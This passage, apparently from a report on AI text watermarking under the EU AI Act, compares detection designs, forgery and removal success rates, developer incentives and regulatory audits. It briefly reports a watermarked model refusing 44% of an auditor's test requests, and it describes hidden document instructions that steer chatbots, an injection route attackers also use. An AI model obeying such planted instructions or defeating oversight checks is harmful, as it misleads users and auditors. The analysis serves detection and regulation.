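S_pub is the passage's score under the published key, and S_priv is its score under the private key. Each word was equally likely to follow either key, so the two scores should be about the same if nobody has tampered with the text. Someone who forges a watermark with the published key raises S_pub but can't see S_priv, so T becomes large and positive. Removing a watermark with the published key makes T strongly negative.

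To decide whether T is suspiciously large, the software calculates the difference between the two scores for each token. In untouched text, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The software therefore flips the signs at random and adds up the differences, repeating this 50,000 times to see how often chance alone gives a total at least as large as T. Suppose a text has only five tokens, with differences of +2, +1, +3, −1 and +2, so that T is 7. Three of the 32 possible combinations of signs give a total of 7 or more, so the probability of a T this large by chance is about 9%. The test flags a text as forged when this probability is below 1 in 1,000.

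Suppose somebody alters a human-written passage of 400 tokens until it scores 520 under the published key, while its private score is still 400. The average is 460, above the threshold of about 445, so the watermark test is positive. But T is 120, and it exceeds 90 in only about 1 in 1,000 unmarked texts of this length, so the developer would conclude that the watermark is a forgery.

Splitting the key weakens detection. The published key controls only half of the words, so it adds half as much to the score, and the public detector needs about four times as much text to match the detection rate of a single key. The developer's test, which uses both keys, needs about twice as much. In the experiments, people who rewrote a text without any detector removed a two-key watermark 82% of the time, compared with 70% for a single-key watermark.

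How much the split helps depends on what the public detector reveals. When the detector gave only yes-or-no answers, forgery almost never succeeded even without the split, and the tampering test caught none of the removal attempts because edits made without scores weaken both halves equally. The split matters more if the developer releases the published key or a detector containing it, because anyone can then see the full scores.

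In that case, forgers who changed individual words passed the public test almost every time. The developer's two tests caught most forgeries by people who didn't allow for the tampering test, but when forgers did allow for it, 44.7% of their attempts passed both. Forgers who rewrote the whole text passed at most 5.9% of the time. Without a split, forgers who could see full scores succeeded 56% of the time while changing only a tenth of the text, so the split provides fairly modest protection against a careful forger.

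Only the developer can compute T, so the editor would have to ask the developer whether a positive result on the public test could be a forgery that the tampering test would catch. Neither test would necessarily reveal that somebody had deleted the "no" from a genuine statement, since a small edit affects both scores in much the same way.

The tampering test also wrongly flagged 0.17% of 5,992 untouched, marked texts as forgeries, so a developer that relied on it would occasionally disown something its model had written.

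The method also works with SynthID-Text, so Anthropic could in principle adapt Claude's watermark to it. Milis and colleagues suggest that other platforms could build the published half into their own tools, and that regulators, social networks and plagiarism checkers could get the full version. For the newsroom, a positive result from the public check would be a good reason to investigate further, but not enough to base a story on.

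### Proving that a private detector ran correctly

The chemical company might deny using Claude and accuse Anthropic of inventing a positive result. The EU Code provides for a signed copy of the result, which would show what the detector reported but not that it calculated the result correctly.

*PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) addresses this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The developer first publishes a commitment to its watermark key, a number that fixes the key without disclosing it, so the developer can't switch keys later.

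When somebody asks about a text, the developer runs its usual detector and attaches a proof. The proof covers each step of the calculation: combining the secret key with the preceding words, computing the number for each word, comparing it with a fixed value and adding up the results. A court or newspaper can use the proof to verify, without seeing the key, that the reported total is correct for that text and the committed key. It can then work out the final score itself.

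Outsiders can't run the detector themselves, so the developer still sees every document they submit and can refuse to check it. PVMark also leaves the underlying watermark's error rates unchanged.

The proof also doesn't show that the developer uses the committed key in its products. A company could commit to one key, mark its output with another, and truthfully prove that nothing matches the first. An outsider could guard against this by generating some text with Claude and asking for a proof that it tests positive for the committed key.

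The proof also reveals the score for the whole passage, so giving a proof to anyone who asks would reveal much of the information that yes-or-no answers keep hidden. A developer could provide proofs only in disputes, or adapt the method to prove only that the score is above a threshold.

Duan and colleagues built versions of their system for three text watermarks, including SynthID-Text. They had to replace some of the calculations in each watermark because proving the standard ones takes a lot of computation. The generator and the detector must use the same calculations, so a developer would have to change how its model chooses words, and couldn't use the new system to prove anything about text it had already watermarked. To save work, the software combines the proofs for many stretches of text into one. The team describes the resulting overhead as low enough for practical use.

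### Testing without the key

An outside auditor may be able to recognise a developer's watermark without the key or the developer's detector. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, March 2026) describes a method for this called TTP-Detect, which requires the auditor to be able to generate text from the model with the watermark switched on or off.

The auditor first collects several thousand pairs of marked and unmarked texts and trains a small language model to tell them apart. To test a press release, the auditor gives the developer's model the first 50 tokens and requests 16 marked and 16 unmarked continuations. The auditor's software then measures in four ways whether the press release resembles the marked set more than the unmarked one. One measurement identifies the examples most similar to it, two compare it with each set as a whole, and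 the fourth measures how predictable its words are to a separate language model. The software combines the four into a single score.

TTP-Detect worked almost perfectly on watermarks that noticeably favour certain words. SynthID-Text, which is designed to leave the overall pattern of word choices unchanged, was much harder to recognise. TTP-Detect found 86% to 91% of its marked texts but also flagged 7% to 22% of unmarked ones. The higher false positive rates came from a collection of texts that the small model had not trained on.

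If the editor thought the press release was 50% likely to carry the watermark, a flag from TTP-Detect would raise that to between 80% and 93%. But if only one text in 1,000 carried the watermark, at most about 1% of the flagged texts would carry it, so TTP-Detect is unsuitable for accusing anyone.

The method also compares marked and unmarked output from the same model, whereas a newsroom usually wants to distinguish a model's text from a person's. The method better suits an auditor who wants to know whether turning on a watermark changes the output at all.

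The test is quick, taking about six seconds to generate the reference texts and less than two for the auditor's calculations. But it requires the on/off switch, which some OpenAI customers have and Claude's users don't. TTP-Detect has not been tried on OpenAI's textGrain. If it worked there, any customer with the switch could build a rough detector without OpenAI's approval.

### Finding the right detector

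Proofs and better tests are of little use to an editor who doesn't know which developer to ask. Signposts and shared query services can solve this, and the EU Code's signatories must adopt one of them or something similar by February 2027.

A file's signed metadata can name the detector to use, but a screenshot loses that metadata. Fairoze and colleagues describe a more durable method, called soft binding, that the C2PA coalition was considering. A checker reads a watermark in the image, or computes a fingerprint from the image, and uses it to find the lost metadata in a database.

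Pasted text has no metadata, so any sign of which developer to ask has to be in the words. The published half of a split key could be used to detect that sign. The editor's software would test the press release with each developer's published key on the newsroom's own computer, and send it only to a developer whose key matched. That developer would then test it with the private key.

This would greatly reduce false positives. Suppose there are 20 developers, each published key has a false positive rate of 1%, and each private key has a rate of 1 in 1,000. About 18% of unmarked texts would match at least one published key by chance, but only about 1 in 5,000 would also pass the private test. If the editor sent every text to all 20 private detectors instead, about 1 in 50 unmarked texts would be falsely flagged. But marked texts have to pass both tests, so the editor would miss more of them,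 especially short ones.

A forged signpost does limited damage if people use it only to decide which developer to ask. It could still waste that developer's time, or start a rumour among readers who don't wait for the private test.

Developers could build a shared query service in several ways:

- **A relay** forwards the text to every member's detector and collects the answers. Each developer keeps its own key, but all of them receive the document.
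- **A joint detector** holds all the members' keys and runs the tests itself. Only one organisation sees the document, but a single leak could expose every member's key.
- **A common watermark** lets one detector recognise several companies' output. Google's portal already does this for images and audio. A flaw in the watermark would affect all the companies that use it.

If the content has a signpost, a relay could follow it. If changes to the content had destroyed the signpost, the editor could decide whether the story justified asking every developer. None of these services proves that its answers are correct, though each developer could attach a PVMark proof to its own answers.

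### How the designs compare

For text, the most practical option today is still a service that returns yes-or-no answers. PVMark would help most in a legal dispute, because it lets a court check the result without giving anyone the key. A public signature suits long documents that stay unedited, and the published half of a split key would give outsiders a useful indication of where a text came from.

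| Design | Who can detect | Who can forge | Survival of editing | Main cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature in the text | Anyone, offline | Only the developer, except by reusing pieces of real output | Very poor | Repeated tries while writing; about 1,000 tokens per signature | Working code, for long texts |
| Two public marks | Anyone, offline | The unforgeable mark resists forgery; the robust one doesn't | One mark survives, the other breaks | Two marks in one text | Research prototype |
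| Signed image description | Anyone, offline | People who can fool the image model | Good against ordinary edits, in theory | Space in the image, or a database | Waiting for better image models |
| DHMark | Anyone with the registry and context | Unresolved | Good against small edits; rewording untested | About three tries per token; a public registry | Key component missing |
| Split keys | Anyone with the published key; the developer with both | Up to 45% of careful attempts pass both tests if full scores are public | Weaker than a single key | Two to four times as much text | Research prototype |
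| PVMark | Only the developer; anyone can verify its proof | Only holders of the secret key, if scores stay restricted | About the same as the original watermark | Changes to the generator; computing each proof | Research prototype |
| TTP-Detect | An auditor with an on/off switch | No key to leak | Good for strong watermarks | Training on thousands of samples; 32 new texts per check | Too many errors on SynthID-Text |
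| Signpost with a private detector | Anyone finds the signpost; the developer confirms | The signpost may be forgeable; the private mark is harder to forge | Fails if either mark is lost | A second mark or a database | Possible now for files; experimental for text |
| Shared query service | Anyone the members admit | Depends on each watermark and on how much the answers reveal | Same as the members' watermarks | More false positives; more companies may see the text | In use for images and audio |

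## Weighing incentives and competition between developers

Most of these designs would burden a developer, for example by slowing its model or requiring it to run another service. The developer could also lose customers to rivals, because people can choose between chatbots and some don't want anyone to be able to tell that they used one.

### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

OpenAI had a text watermark long before the EU required one. In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had discussed the project for about two years and had a usable tool for about one. Releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button", according to The Decoder (2024).

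The Journal also reported on two surveys from April 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2024). In a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned, people supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In OpenAI's survey of ChatGPT users, 69% expected detection to lead to false accusations, and close to 30% expected to use ChatGPT less if it marked its text and a competing chatbot did not.

Some news reports left out that the survey asked what users would do if ChatGPT had a watermark and a rival did not. The Independent's *OpenAI has built a system that can identify text made by ChatGPT* reported only that nearly 30% would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark. Users might have answered differently if every chatbot had one. The figure also doesn't measure how much less they would use ChatGPT. If 30% of users each cut their use by a third, total use would fall by about 10%.

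OpenAI gave other reasons in an update to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It called the watermark highly accurate but easy to defeat by translating the text or rewording it with another model. It worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to write in English as a second language. It had also put images and audio first because they were widely considered riskier. The update doesn't mention losing customers, but OpenAI could have worried about that too. A legal duty on all developers to watermark text could stop customers leaving for an unmarked rival, but it would not make the watermark harder to remove.

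Willison concluded that a watermark on one company's text was ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, because a determined cheat could use another company's model. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in *Position*. They doubt that regulation alone can solve the problem, because companies in unregulated regions can still compete and people can run open models on their own machines.

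### What the EU duty changed

When Liu and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of only one deployed text watermark, Google's. Anthropic and OpenAI announced theirs within about two months of the EU duty taking effect in August 2026, and both cited the AI Act as the reason.

Anthropic marks text everywhere because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region, and says it will keep evaluating other approaches. OpenAI limits its default watermark to the EU, which it says gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", as Rijo reports.

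A consultant who dislikes watermarks therefore has a reason to choose ChatGPT over Claude in Toronto, but the reason is much weaker in Paris, where both companies mark text. A company that builds a writing assistant on one of these models and sells it only in Canada has the same reason to choose OpenAI, because it can leave OpenAI's optional API watermark off but can't turn off Claude's.

### How users reacted

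Anthropic's announcement was something like a real test of the survey answers, because OpenAI was not yet marking text. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) relays a Business Insider report that dozens of people said on X that they had cancelled Claude over the watermark. Business Insider interviewed four people who said they had cancelled, some of whom showed cancellation confirmations.

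Even if 100 people had cancelled plans costing $100 a month, Anthropic would have lost only $120,000 a year. It had 300,000 business customers in September 2025, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the same story. Anthropic said cancellations had not risen.

That statement covered only the first few days. Companies with contracts can't leave that quickly, and people can use a product less without cancelling it. There seem to be no published figures on how many users switched in the following months. The early evidence suggests that fewer people acted than the survey answers implied, but it doesn't rule out a slow loss of users.

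The people who complained weren't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. 凤凰网科技 describes Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy and used Claude mainly for coding. He worried that his own writing would carry a watermark after Claude translated it, checked its spelling or corrected its citations, which could cause trouble at universities or employers with strict AI rules. Others didn't want a lasting mark on work for clients. Villarroya was moving to Cursor, a coding tool, and xAI's Grok. Some users were considering Chinese models, according to the article's headline.

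Switching providers to avoid a watermark may not help for long, since Article 50(2) also applies to other companies that offer generative AI systems in the EU. Switching helps if the new provider breaks the law or, like OpenAI, limits its watermark to the EU.

Liu and colleagues give an example of customers accepting a far more revealing mark. Songs from Apple's iTunes Store carried the buyer's name, email address or account ID, which anyone could read with ordinary software. Apple kept this mark when it removed its copying restrictions between 2007 and 2009. Liu and colleagues credit the store's success to cheap songs that were easy to buy and worked smoothly with the iPod. But the mark mattered only if a buyer passed on the file, whereas people routinely use Claude to write text that they give to teachers, clients and employers.

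### A two-developer example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers A and B each earn 100 when neither marks its text. Marking is worth 4 to a developer, because the developer can then recognise its own output and attract business customers who need marked text. If only one marks, customers worth 10 leave it for the other. If both mark, those customers stay where they are.

| | B doesn't mark | B marks |
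|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't mark** | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 110, B earns 94 |
| **A marks** | A earns 94, B earns 110 | A earns 104, B earns 104 |

A earns 6 more by not marking, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So neither marks and each earns 100, although each would earn 104 if both marked.

A legal duty to mark outputs can change this if breaking it costs more than 6 on average. If the regulator catches half of the companies that don't mark their outputs, the fine has to be more than 12. Both developers then mark, and neither loses customers to the other.

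But the duty applies only in the EU. Elsewhere the table still applies, and OpenAI has chosen to leave its watermark off by default, as the table predicts. Anthropic is in the position of the developer that earns 94. If its real losses were as large as those in the table, it would have a strong reason to find a way to limit its watermark to the EU.

But the result depends on how many customers would leave over marking. If the only developer to mark its output lost 3 instead of 10, it would earn 101 and would benefit from marking even without a law. No rise in Claude cancellations has been reported, which makes this more plausible than it looked from the 2023 survey.

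### Adding public detection

Public detection makes a watermark a bigger drawback for people who want to hide their use of AI, because any client or teacher could check their work. It also makes the watermark more useful to other people. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* suggests that a watermark could help a creator explain how they made a piece, or help a business verify work from a supplier. Both would need access to the detector.

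Suppose both developers now mark their text, as the law requires, and each decides whether to open its detector to the public. Opening it raises the value of marking from 4 to 6, because some customers want to be able to check. But if only one developer opens its detector, customers worth 15 leave it for its rival.

| | B's detector is private | B's detector is public |
|---|---|---|
| **A's detector is private** | A earns 104, B earns 104 | A earns 119, B earns 91 |
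| **A's detector is public** | A earns 91, B earns 119 | A earns 106, B earns 106 |

Each developer keeps its detector private, although they would earn slightly more if both opened theirs. Requiring developers to mark text doesn't solve this, so the law would also have to require public access to the detectors. The EU Code requires public access for images, audio and video but allows restrictions for text. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict access to their text detectors.

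This doesn't show that competition is the reason. OpenAI cites the risk of wrong results, which could lead it to the same choice even without rivals. Anthropic's plans also seem to have been more open at first. In August, 凤凰网科技 reported that the company intended to offer a free interface for users and third parties to check text for the watermark, but in December Anthropic was still restricting the detector.

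OpenAI opened its image checker in May 2026, before the EU duty applied, so it evidently didn't expect to lose many customers by making its images publicly detectable. Perhaps fewer people need to hide that ChatGPT made a picture than that it wrote an essay.

The table also leaves out everyone who isn't a customer. If public detection were worth 40 to editors, teachers and readers, none of that would appear in either developer's earnings. A lawmaker could therefore reasonably require public detection even if it cost both companies money.

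### Marks that customers ask for

Some watermarks might attract customers. Liu and colleagues suggest that a university could have a chatbot watermark its summaries of restricted documents. The university would hold the key, so it could trace a leaked summary. The developer wouldn't have to run a public detector or worry that the watermark would drive away the customer who asked for it.

In in-context watermarking, the person who wants to detect AI use puts hidden instructions in a document. A conference organiser could put them in a paper sent out for review. If a reviewer gives the paper to a chatbot, the instructions make the chatbot write its review with a pattern that the organiser can recognise. The chatbot's developer doesn't need to build anything, and other customers' text stays unmarked.

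However, this works only if chatbots follow hidden instructions in documents. Attackers use such instructions to hijack AI systems, and a developer that trains its model to ignore them would probably disable this kind of watermark too. The watermark also catches only people who paste that particular document into a chatbot, so it would not help a newsroom find out where a press release came from.

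### Knowing where one's own text goes

A private detector gives the developer information about its own product that nobody else has. Anthropic could scan thousands of company websites and estimate how many used Claude for their text. A market researcher or a rival would have to rely on classifiers or surveys, and couldn't easily check any figure Anthropic published. Vetted access helps independent researchers, but the Code's list of experts doesn't include competitors.

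Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Liu and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could use its watermark to recognise its own model's answers and vote for them.

A developer that used its watermark detector to find and vote for its own model's answers on a leaderboard could set a much looser threshold than a newsroom would accept, because a few votes for the wrong model would hardly matter. With a false positive rate of 10%, the detector in the worked example would recognise about 95% of the developer's own 400-token answers. Giving everyone the detector would not prevent this kind of voting, since anyone could then recognise the answers. The leaderboard's organisers would have to look for suspicious voting or ask developers to switch the watermark off during tests.

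Liu and colleagues also raise antitrust concerns about restricting access to detectors. If checking text became an important service, a developer could favour its business partners when granting access, or refuse access to a company that wanted to build a competing product.

### Tracing whether a rival trained on the text

A watermark can also help a developer detect whether a rival trained a model on its output, a practice called distillation. Liu and colleagues report that some text watermarks survive it. The new model learns the original model's slight preferences for certain words. If Claude's watermark key favours "overcast" after a particular phrase, a model trained on enough of Claude's text may favour it there too.

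This trace could be far too faint to detect in a press release, but the developer can generate as much text as it likes with the rival's model. Suppose training on marked text has raised the rival's average score under the developer's key from 1 to 1.005 per token. In a 400-token passage, this adds 2 points, while chance typically moves the score by 20. In a million tokens, it adds 5,000 points, while chance typically moves the score by about 1,000. An increase that large would arise by chance less than once in a million tests, as long as the developer counts repeated phrases only once.

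Someone with a yes-or-no detector could not repeat this test. If they split the million tokens into 2,500 passages of 400 tokens, the detector would flag an average of about 2.5 passages from a rival's model with no trace of the watermark, and about 3.5 from one with this trace. That difference is too small to detect in a single trial. Vetted access like OpenAI's therefore doesn't let an outsider investigate distillation effectively.

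Even a clear trace of Claude's watermark in a rival's model would not prove that the rival had deliberately copied Claude. People post Claude's text on the web, so a company that collects web pages for training may pick up a lot of it without querying Claude. The strength of the resulting trace would depend on the watermark and the training data, and Anthropic has not said whether Claude's watermark survives distillation.

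The rival would also have to trust the accuser's key. Liu and colleagues point out that a dishonest watermark owner could make a false claim by withholding or falsifying the key. They discuss watermarks in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, but the same problem arises here. They propose that a platform such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, keep verified records of watermarks and act as a neutral arbiter. Committing to a key in advance, as PVMark requires, would also stop a developer from choosing one afterwards to fit the accusation.

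A rival could use a public yes-or-no detector to discard watermarked passages before training. In the worked example, the rival would discard about 41% of the watermarked 400-token passages. The rest would score about 446 on average, compared with 400 for unwatermarked text, so training on them could still leave a trace in the rival's model. A detector that showed full scores would let the rival remove far more of the watermarked text.

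### Depending on a rival's watermark

OpenAI uses Google's SynthID watermark for images and audio. It had already put a different audio watermark in its Voice Engine model and visible watermarks on Sora videos. Adopting SynthID gave OpenAI an established watermark, and people can now check ChatGPT images on Google's portal without knowing which company to ask.

OpenAI now depends on a competitor, Google, for part of its legal compliance. If Google changes the technology or someone finds a flaw in it, OpenAI's images are affected too. People who check ChatGPT images on Google's portal also give Google information about how OpenAI's product is used.

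Leaving could be difficult because the Code requires a replacement detector to recognise content that the company marked earlier. If OpenAI moved to its own image watermark in 2028, it would still need a way to detect SynthID in two years of older images. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement what would happen to detection if the partnership ended.

Anthropic depends on Google much less, although its text watermark is a version of Google's SynthID-Text. Google published the method, and Anthropic uses it with its own key and detector. Google can't read Claude's watermark without that key and can't withdraw a method it has already published. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, so other companies could adopt it in the same way.

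### Costs for small firms

InfoQ reports that Google's SynthID-Text code works with Hugging Face's software, so a small developer doesn't have to invent its own watermark. But someone still has to run a detector, protect its key, approve applicants and handle disputed results. If this work cost €400,000 a year, it would take 0.04% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of €1 billion, but 8% at one with €5 million.

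Vetted access can cost more to administer than an open service because staff have to review applications. An open service doesn't require this review but may need more computing power and better protection against abuse. A small firm could cut both costs by releasing its detector as software, but anyone could then see the full scores.

A start-up that builds on Claude gets the watermark at no extra charge, but it still has to work out for itself what Article 50 requires of its product. Only selected businesses can use Anthropic's detector to check that their output carries the watermark. With a public detector, any start-up could test its own product before a regulator or customer did.

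### Firms that sell classifiers

When developers keep their detectors private, they leave a market for third-party classifiers. Axios reports that the newsletter platform Substack has built Pangram's classifier into its service. Substack therefore doesn't have to apply to each developer for access to its detector.

Public watermark detectors would take some business from companies that sell AI-text detection, such as Pangram, especially for long, unedited text from developers that watermark their output. A company like Pangram could check for public watermarks first and run its classifier on everything else. It could also use the texts that tested positive for a watermark to train its classifier to recognize output from new models.

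Whether it could do so commercially would depend on the terms. Google's portal bans bulk checking, and the Code's list of experts with free access doesn't include firms that sell detection. A developer that refused these firms access would protect its watermark from more testing but also keep a competing detection service from improving.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. Separate software, not the weights, usually adds the text watermark as each word is chosen, so the person running the model can turn the watermark off or never install it. No public or private detector can then find a watermark in the text.

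Developers can put marks in a model's weights. Liu and colleagues describe training a model to give a fixed answer to a secret phrase, or to show subtle preferences across many questions. These marks help a developer recognise a stolen copy of its model. They don't identify text the model writes, so they would not help the newsroom check where a press release came from.

Open-weight models also weaken the effect of a common duty. Suppose each developer in the example loses customers worth 3 to open-weight models when both mark their text. Each then earns 101 instead of 104. If each loses 6, each earns 98, which is less than the 100 they earned when neither marked. Both would then be better off without the duty, even though it still stops them losing customers to each other.

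Public detection could push more people towards open-weight models, because it makes AI use harder to hide with commercial ones. Running a model at home takes some effort and suitable hardware, and many people won't bother. But it is getting easier. In November 2026, Willison was running Qwen 3.8, a model with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop.

### Whether private detectors protect users

The case for keeping detectors private is strongest for people who use AI legitimately but could suffer if others found out. A freelance translator may fear that a client will see a positive result and refuse to pay, without asking how much of the work the translator did. Second-language writers face a similar risk. If only approved organisations can check for a watermark, most clients will never find it.

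But universities, regulators and the police are on the Code's list, so private detection offers the least protection against the institutions that can do the most harm. ArentFox Schiff notes that writers also can't see whether their own text carries a watermark. A translator who could run the detector could at least find out before sending the work.

Liu and colleagues suggest a watermark that records more than whether AI generated the text, so that people could get more credit for their own contribution. For example, distinguishing translation from original writing would help people who use AI to translate. Such a watermark would need more text to carry the extra information, and users would want assurance that the information didn't identify them.

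### Whether private detectors protect investment

Developers can also argue that private detection protects their investment in models and watermarks. The watermarking method doesn't need this protection, since Google has published its method and OpenAI plans to publish its own. A public service that gave yes-or-no answers would not reveal developers' secret keys.

The stronger argument is that a developer benefits from being the only one able to recognise its output. It can keep that output out of its own training data while rivals accidentally train on it, and it may be able to catch rivals that deliberately copy its model. Public detection would let rivals filter out the text too, so the developer would gain less from marking it.

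Suppose this reduced the value of marking in the example from 4 to 2. If a developer lost customers worth 3 by marking alone, it would earn 101 with a private detector and 99 with a public one, so it would mark voluntarily only if the detector were private. In the EU, the developer has to mark its text anyway, so lawmakers don't need to preserve the reward for marking. Where marking is voluntary, requiring public detection of every mark could persuade some developers not to mark.

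## Checking a developer's detector as a regulator

A developer can lose customers by marking its outputs, so a regulator has good reason not to rely on the developer's own test results. But until the AI Office endorses common benchmarks, the Code accepts the results that signatories report from testing their marks and detectors against internal ones. A regulator therefore has to run a separate test to find out whether outputs are marked and detectable.

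In the EU, the responsible regulator depends on who built the product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) makes the AI Office the only supervisor, with some exceptions, of systems built by the developer of the underlying model, such as ChatGPT and Claude. A national market surveillance authority would normally supervise a start-up's writing assistant built on Claude. If that authority suspects Anthropic itself, it can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will.

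### Collect outputs through ordinary accounts

The regulator should generate the test outputs itself, since a developer could supply samples it knows its detector recognises. It should also use ordinary customer accounts, so the developer can't treat the regulator's requests differently. EU law lets market surveillance authorities acquire product samples under a cover identity, and the AI Office has the same powers.

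The accounts need to cover every way people in the EU reach the model. For Claude, these include Anthropic's own products and three companies' cloud services. For ChatGPT, the accounts must be in the EU, because unmarked text from an account in Chicago would not show a breach.

Thirty outputs per route are enough to reveal a large gap. If one in ten outputs from a cloud service had no watermark, the chance that all 30 had one would be about 4% (0.9^30).

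These outputs should be long, perhaps 2,000 tokens each. The detector in the worked example catches over 99% of marked passages at 1,600 tokens, so a negative result at 2,000 tokens probably means the text has no watermark. At 400 tokens, the detector may have missed a watermark. The regulator should also ask the model to write something new, because Article 50(2) exempts standard editing that doesn't substantially change what the user supplied.

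*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators before the duty applied and found adequate watermarking in 38% of them. Meta said it put an invisible watermark in its images but did not share the detector, so outsiders could not confirm this. But a regulator can require access, because signatories to the Code must provide it on a reasoned request and the AI Office can order it.

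### Mix the samples and submit them blind

The regulator then adds human writing and text from other developers' models to the test. Old books and newspapers contain no watermark, but a developer might recognise them as test material, so some of the human writing should be new. Text from other models shows whether the detector responds to the developer's own watermark or to AI style in general. If Anthropic's service were a classifier, it would probably flag text from Gemini too.

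A developer could also cheat by searching saved copies of its outputs instead of looking for a watermark. The regulator can catch this with OpenAI's API by generating text with the watermark switched off. If the detector flags much of that text, something other than the watermark is producing the result. The Code allows searches of saved outputs as an extra method, but the detector has to report which technique its result is based on.

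One official should number the samples at random and keep the list of their origins. A colleague who hasn't seen the list then submits them and records the answers. Before testing starts, they should write down the pass mark and the planned edits, and deposit a hash of this plan and the list with an outside body. If the developer later disputes the findings, the regulator can use the hash to show that it didn't change the plan or the list.

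*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) shows why the plan matters. Desyatirikov tried to find Claude's watermark without the key or the detector, by measuring whether a preceding string of digits influenced which of four fruits the model named. The first ten versions of the test found nothing on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. A regulator who stopped there might have wrongly accused Anthropic of leaving its text unmarked.

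Experiments on a small open model suggested one possible explanation. SynthID-Text skips the watermark when a sequence of words repeats. If Claude's version also counts repeats of sequences in the user's prompt, the test examined text that had no watermark.

A redesigned test found a clear shift in Fable's choices and none in two Claude models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some digit strings much more often than others. Desyatirikov's plan had ruled out reporting a positive result in that case, so the test was inconclusive.

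A regulator with access to the detector avoids most of these problems but still has to decide in advance how to score unanswered requests. Counting each one as an error would stop a developer from improving its results by declining difficult samples.

### Choose the sample sizes

Suppose the regulator submits 3,000 unmarked texts and the detector flags none. If the true false positive rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of no flags would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. The regulator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

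The same calculation works for missed watermarks. If the detector missed 1% of marked texts, it would catch all 300 in a test only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). Catching all 300 therefore supports a miss rate below about 1%. In general, if a detector makes no errors in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n.

A rule that allows no false flags would fail many good detectors. A detector with an actual false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the target, would still flag at least one of 3,000 texts about 26% of the time. A larger sample lets the regulator allow a few false flags and still draw the same conclusion.

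| False flags allowed | Unmarked texts needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance that a detector with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 92% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 99% |

The regulator has to choose a row before the test. If it started with 3,000 texts, saw one flag and kept adding texts until the total looked acceptable, it could no longer claim 95% confidence.

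The result is also an average over the whole collection. If only 300 of the 3,000 texts came from second-language writers, finding no flags among them would only support a flag rate below about 1% for that group. The texts should come from many sources, because 3,000 extracts from 50 books repeat many of the same phrases and provide less evidence than 3,000 separate texts.

These targets match the top marks on a scorecard proposed by Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, which requires a false positive rate below 0.1%, a miss rate below 1% and confirmation by at least two independent laboratories. Signed metadata, image watermarks and watermarks in long documents might pass, but short text will not. In OpenAI's own tests, the detector missed 8% of unedited 400-token passages, so a regulator should expect about 24 misses in 300.

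For short text, it makes more sense to estimate the detection rate and compare it with the rate in the developer's documents. If the detector found 276 of 300 passages, the true rate would probably lie between 88% and 95%, which is consistent with OpenAI's 92%.

The regulator needs to measure false positives in the same test, because OpenAI's published figure is for a false positive rate of 1%. A live detector with that setting would flag about 30 of 3,000 unmarked texts. If it flagged none of them and only 60% of the marked passages, OpenAI would probably be using a stricter threshold than the one behind that figure.

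A poor score isn't automatically a breach, since Article 50(2) sets no error rate and requires only what is technically feasible. Edwards (2026) argues in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think* that, for this reason, a tool for removing Claude's watermark doesn't realistically threaten Anthropic's compliance. She expects enforcers to take the Code into account even though it is voluntary. The regulator would have a stronger case if a detector did much worse than its developer claimed in its own documents, or than rivals' detectors did on the same samples.

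### Repeat the test after ordinary edits

The Code lists the changes that signatories must plan for, including replaced words, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, new file formats, and printing and scanning. The regulator should apply each change to about 300 marked texts, which is enough to estimate a detection rate to within about 5 or 6 percentage points.

The regulator should edit the unmarked texts in the same way, to find out whether editing causes false flags. The editing tool must not add its own watermark. If an official used Claude to paraphrase the human-written texts, Anthropic's detector would correctly flag the results, but the regulator would wrongly count them as false positives.

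*Watermarking* recommends asking which evidence survives which changes, and at what error rates. A regulator could publish its findings as a table, with a row for each kind of edit and separate columns for misses and false flags. A single verdict of "robust" would hide the difference between replacing a few words and translating the whole text.

### Repeat it after updates

A test result can go out of date within weeks. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic still listed Desyatirikov's two comparison models as having no text watermark, but by 8 November it listed both as watermarked. When Desyatirikov tested them again, one showed a shift as large as Fable's, this time without any refusals.

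Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday recommend audits before release, at regular intervals afterwards, and after any attack or failure. Each audit should include new outputs, since an update may change how the model applies the watermark. It should also include some of the old samples, to check whether the detector has changed.

In the worked example, tightening the detector's false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would cut the share of 400-token passages it catches from about 72% to 41%. If the regulator tested the same 300 stored passages before and after the change, the number of positives would fall from about 216 to 123. Because the passages are the same, the drop must come from the detector. The regulator should keep some stored passages unused, in case the developer has learned to recognise the others.

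### What can go wrong under each arrangement

| Problem | Private detection | Vetted access | Public detection | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer recognises the test | It runs every test itself | The account may identify the regulator | Difficult if the regulator uses ordinary accounts | Blind samples; an independent laboratory |
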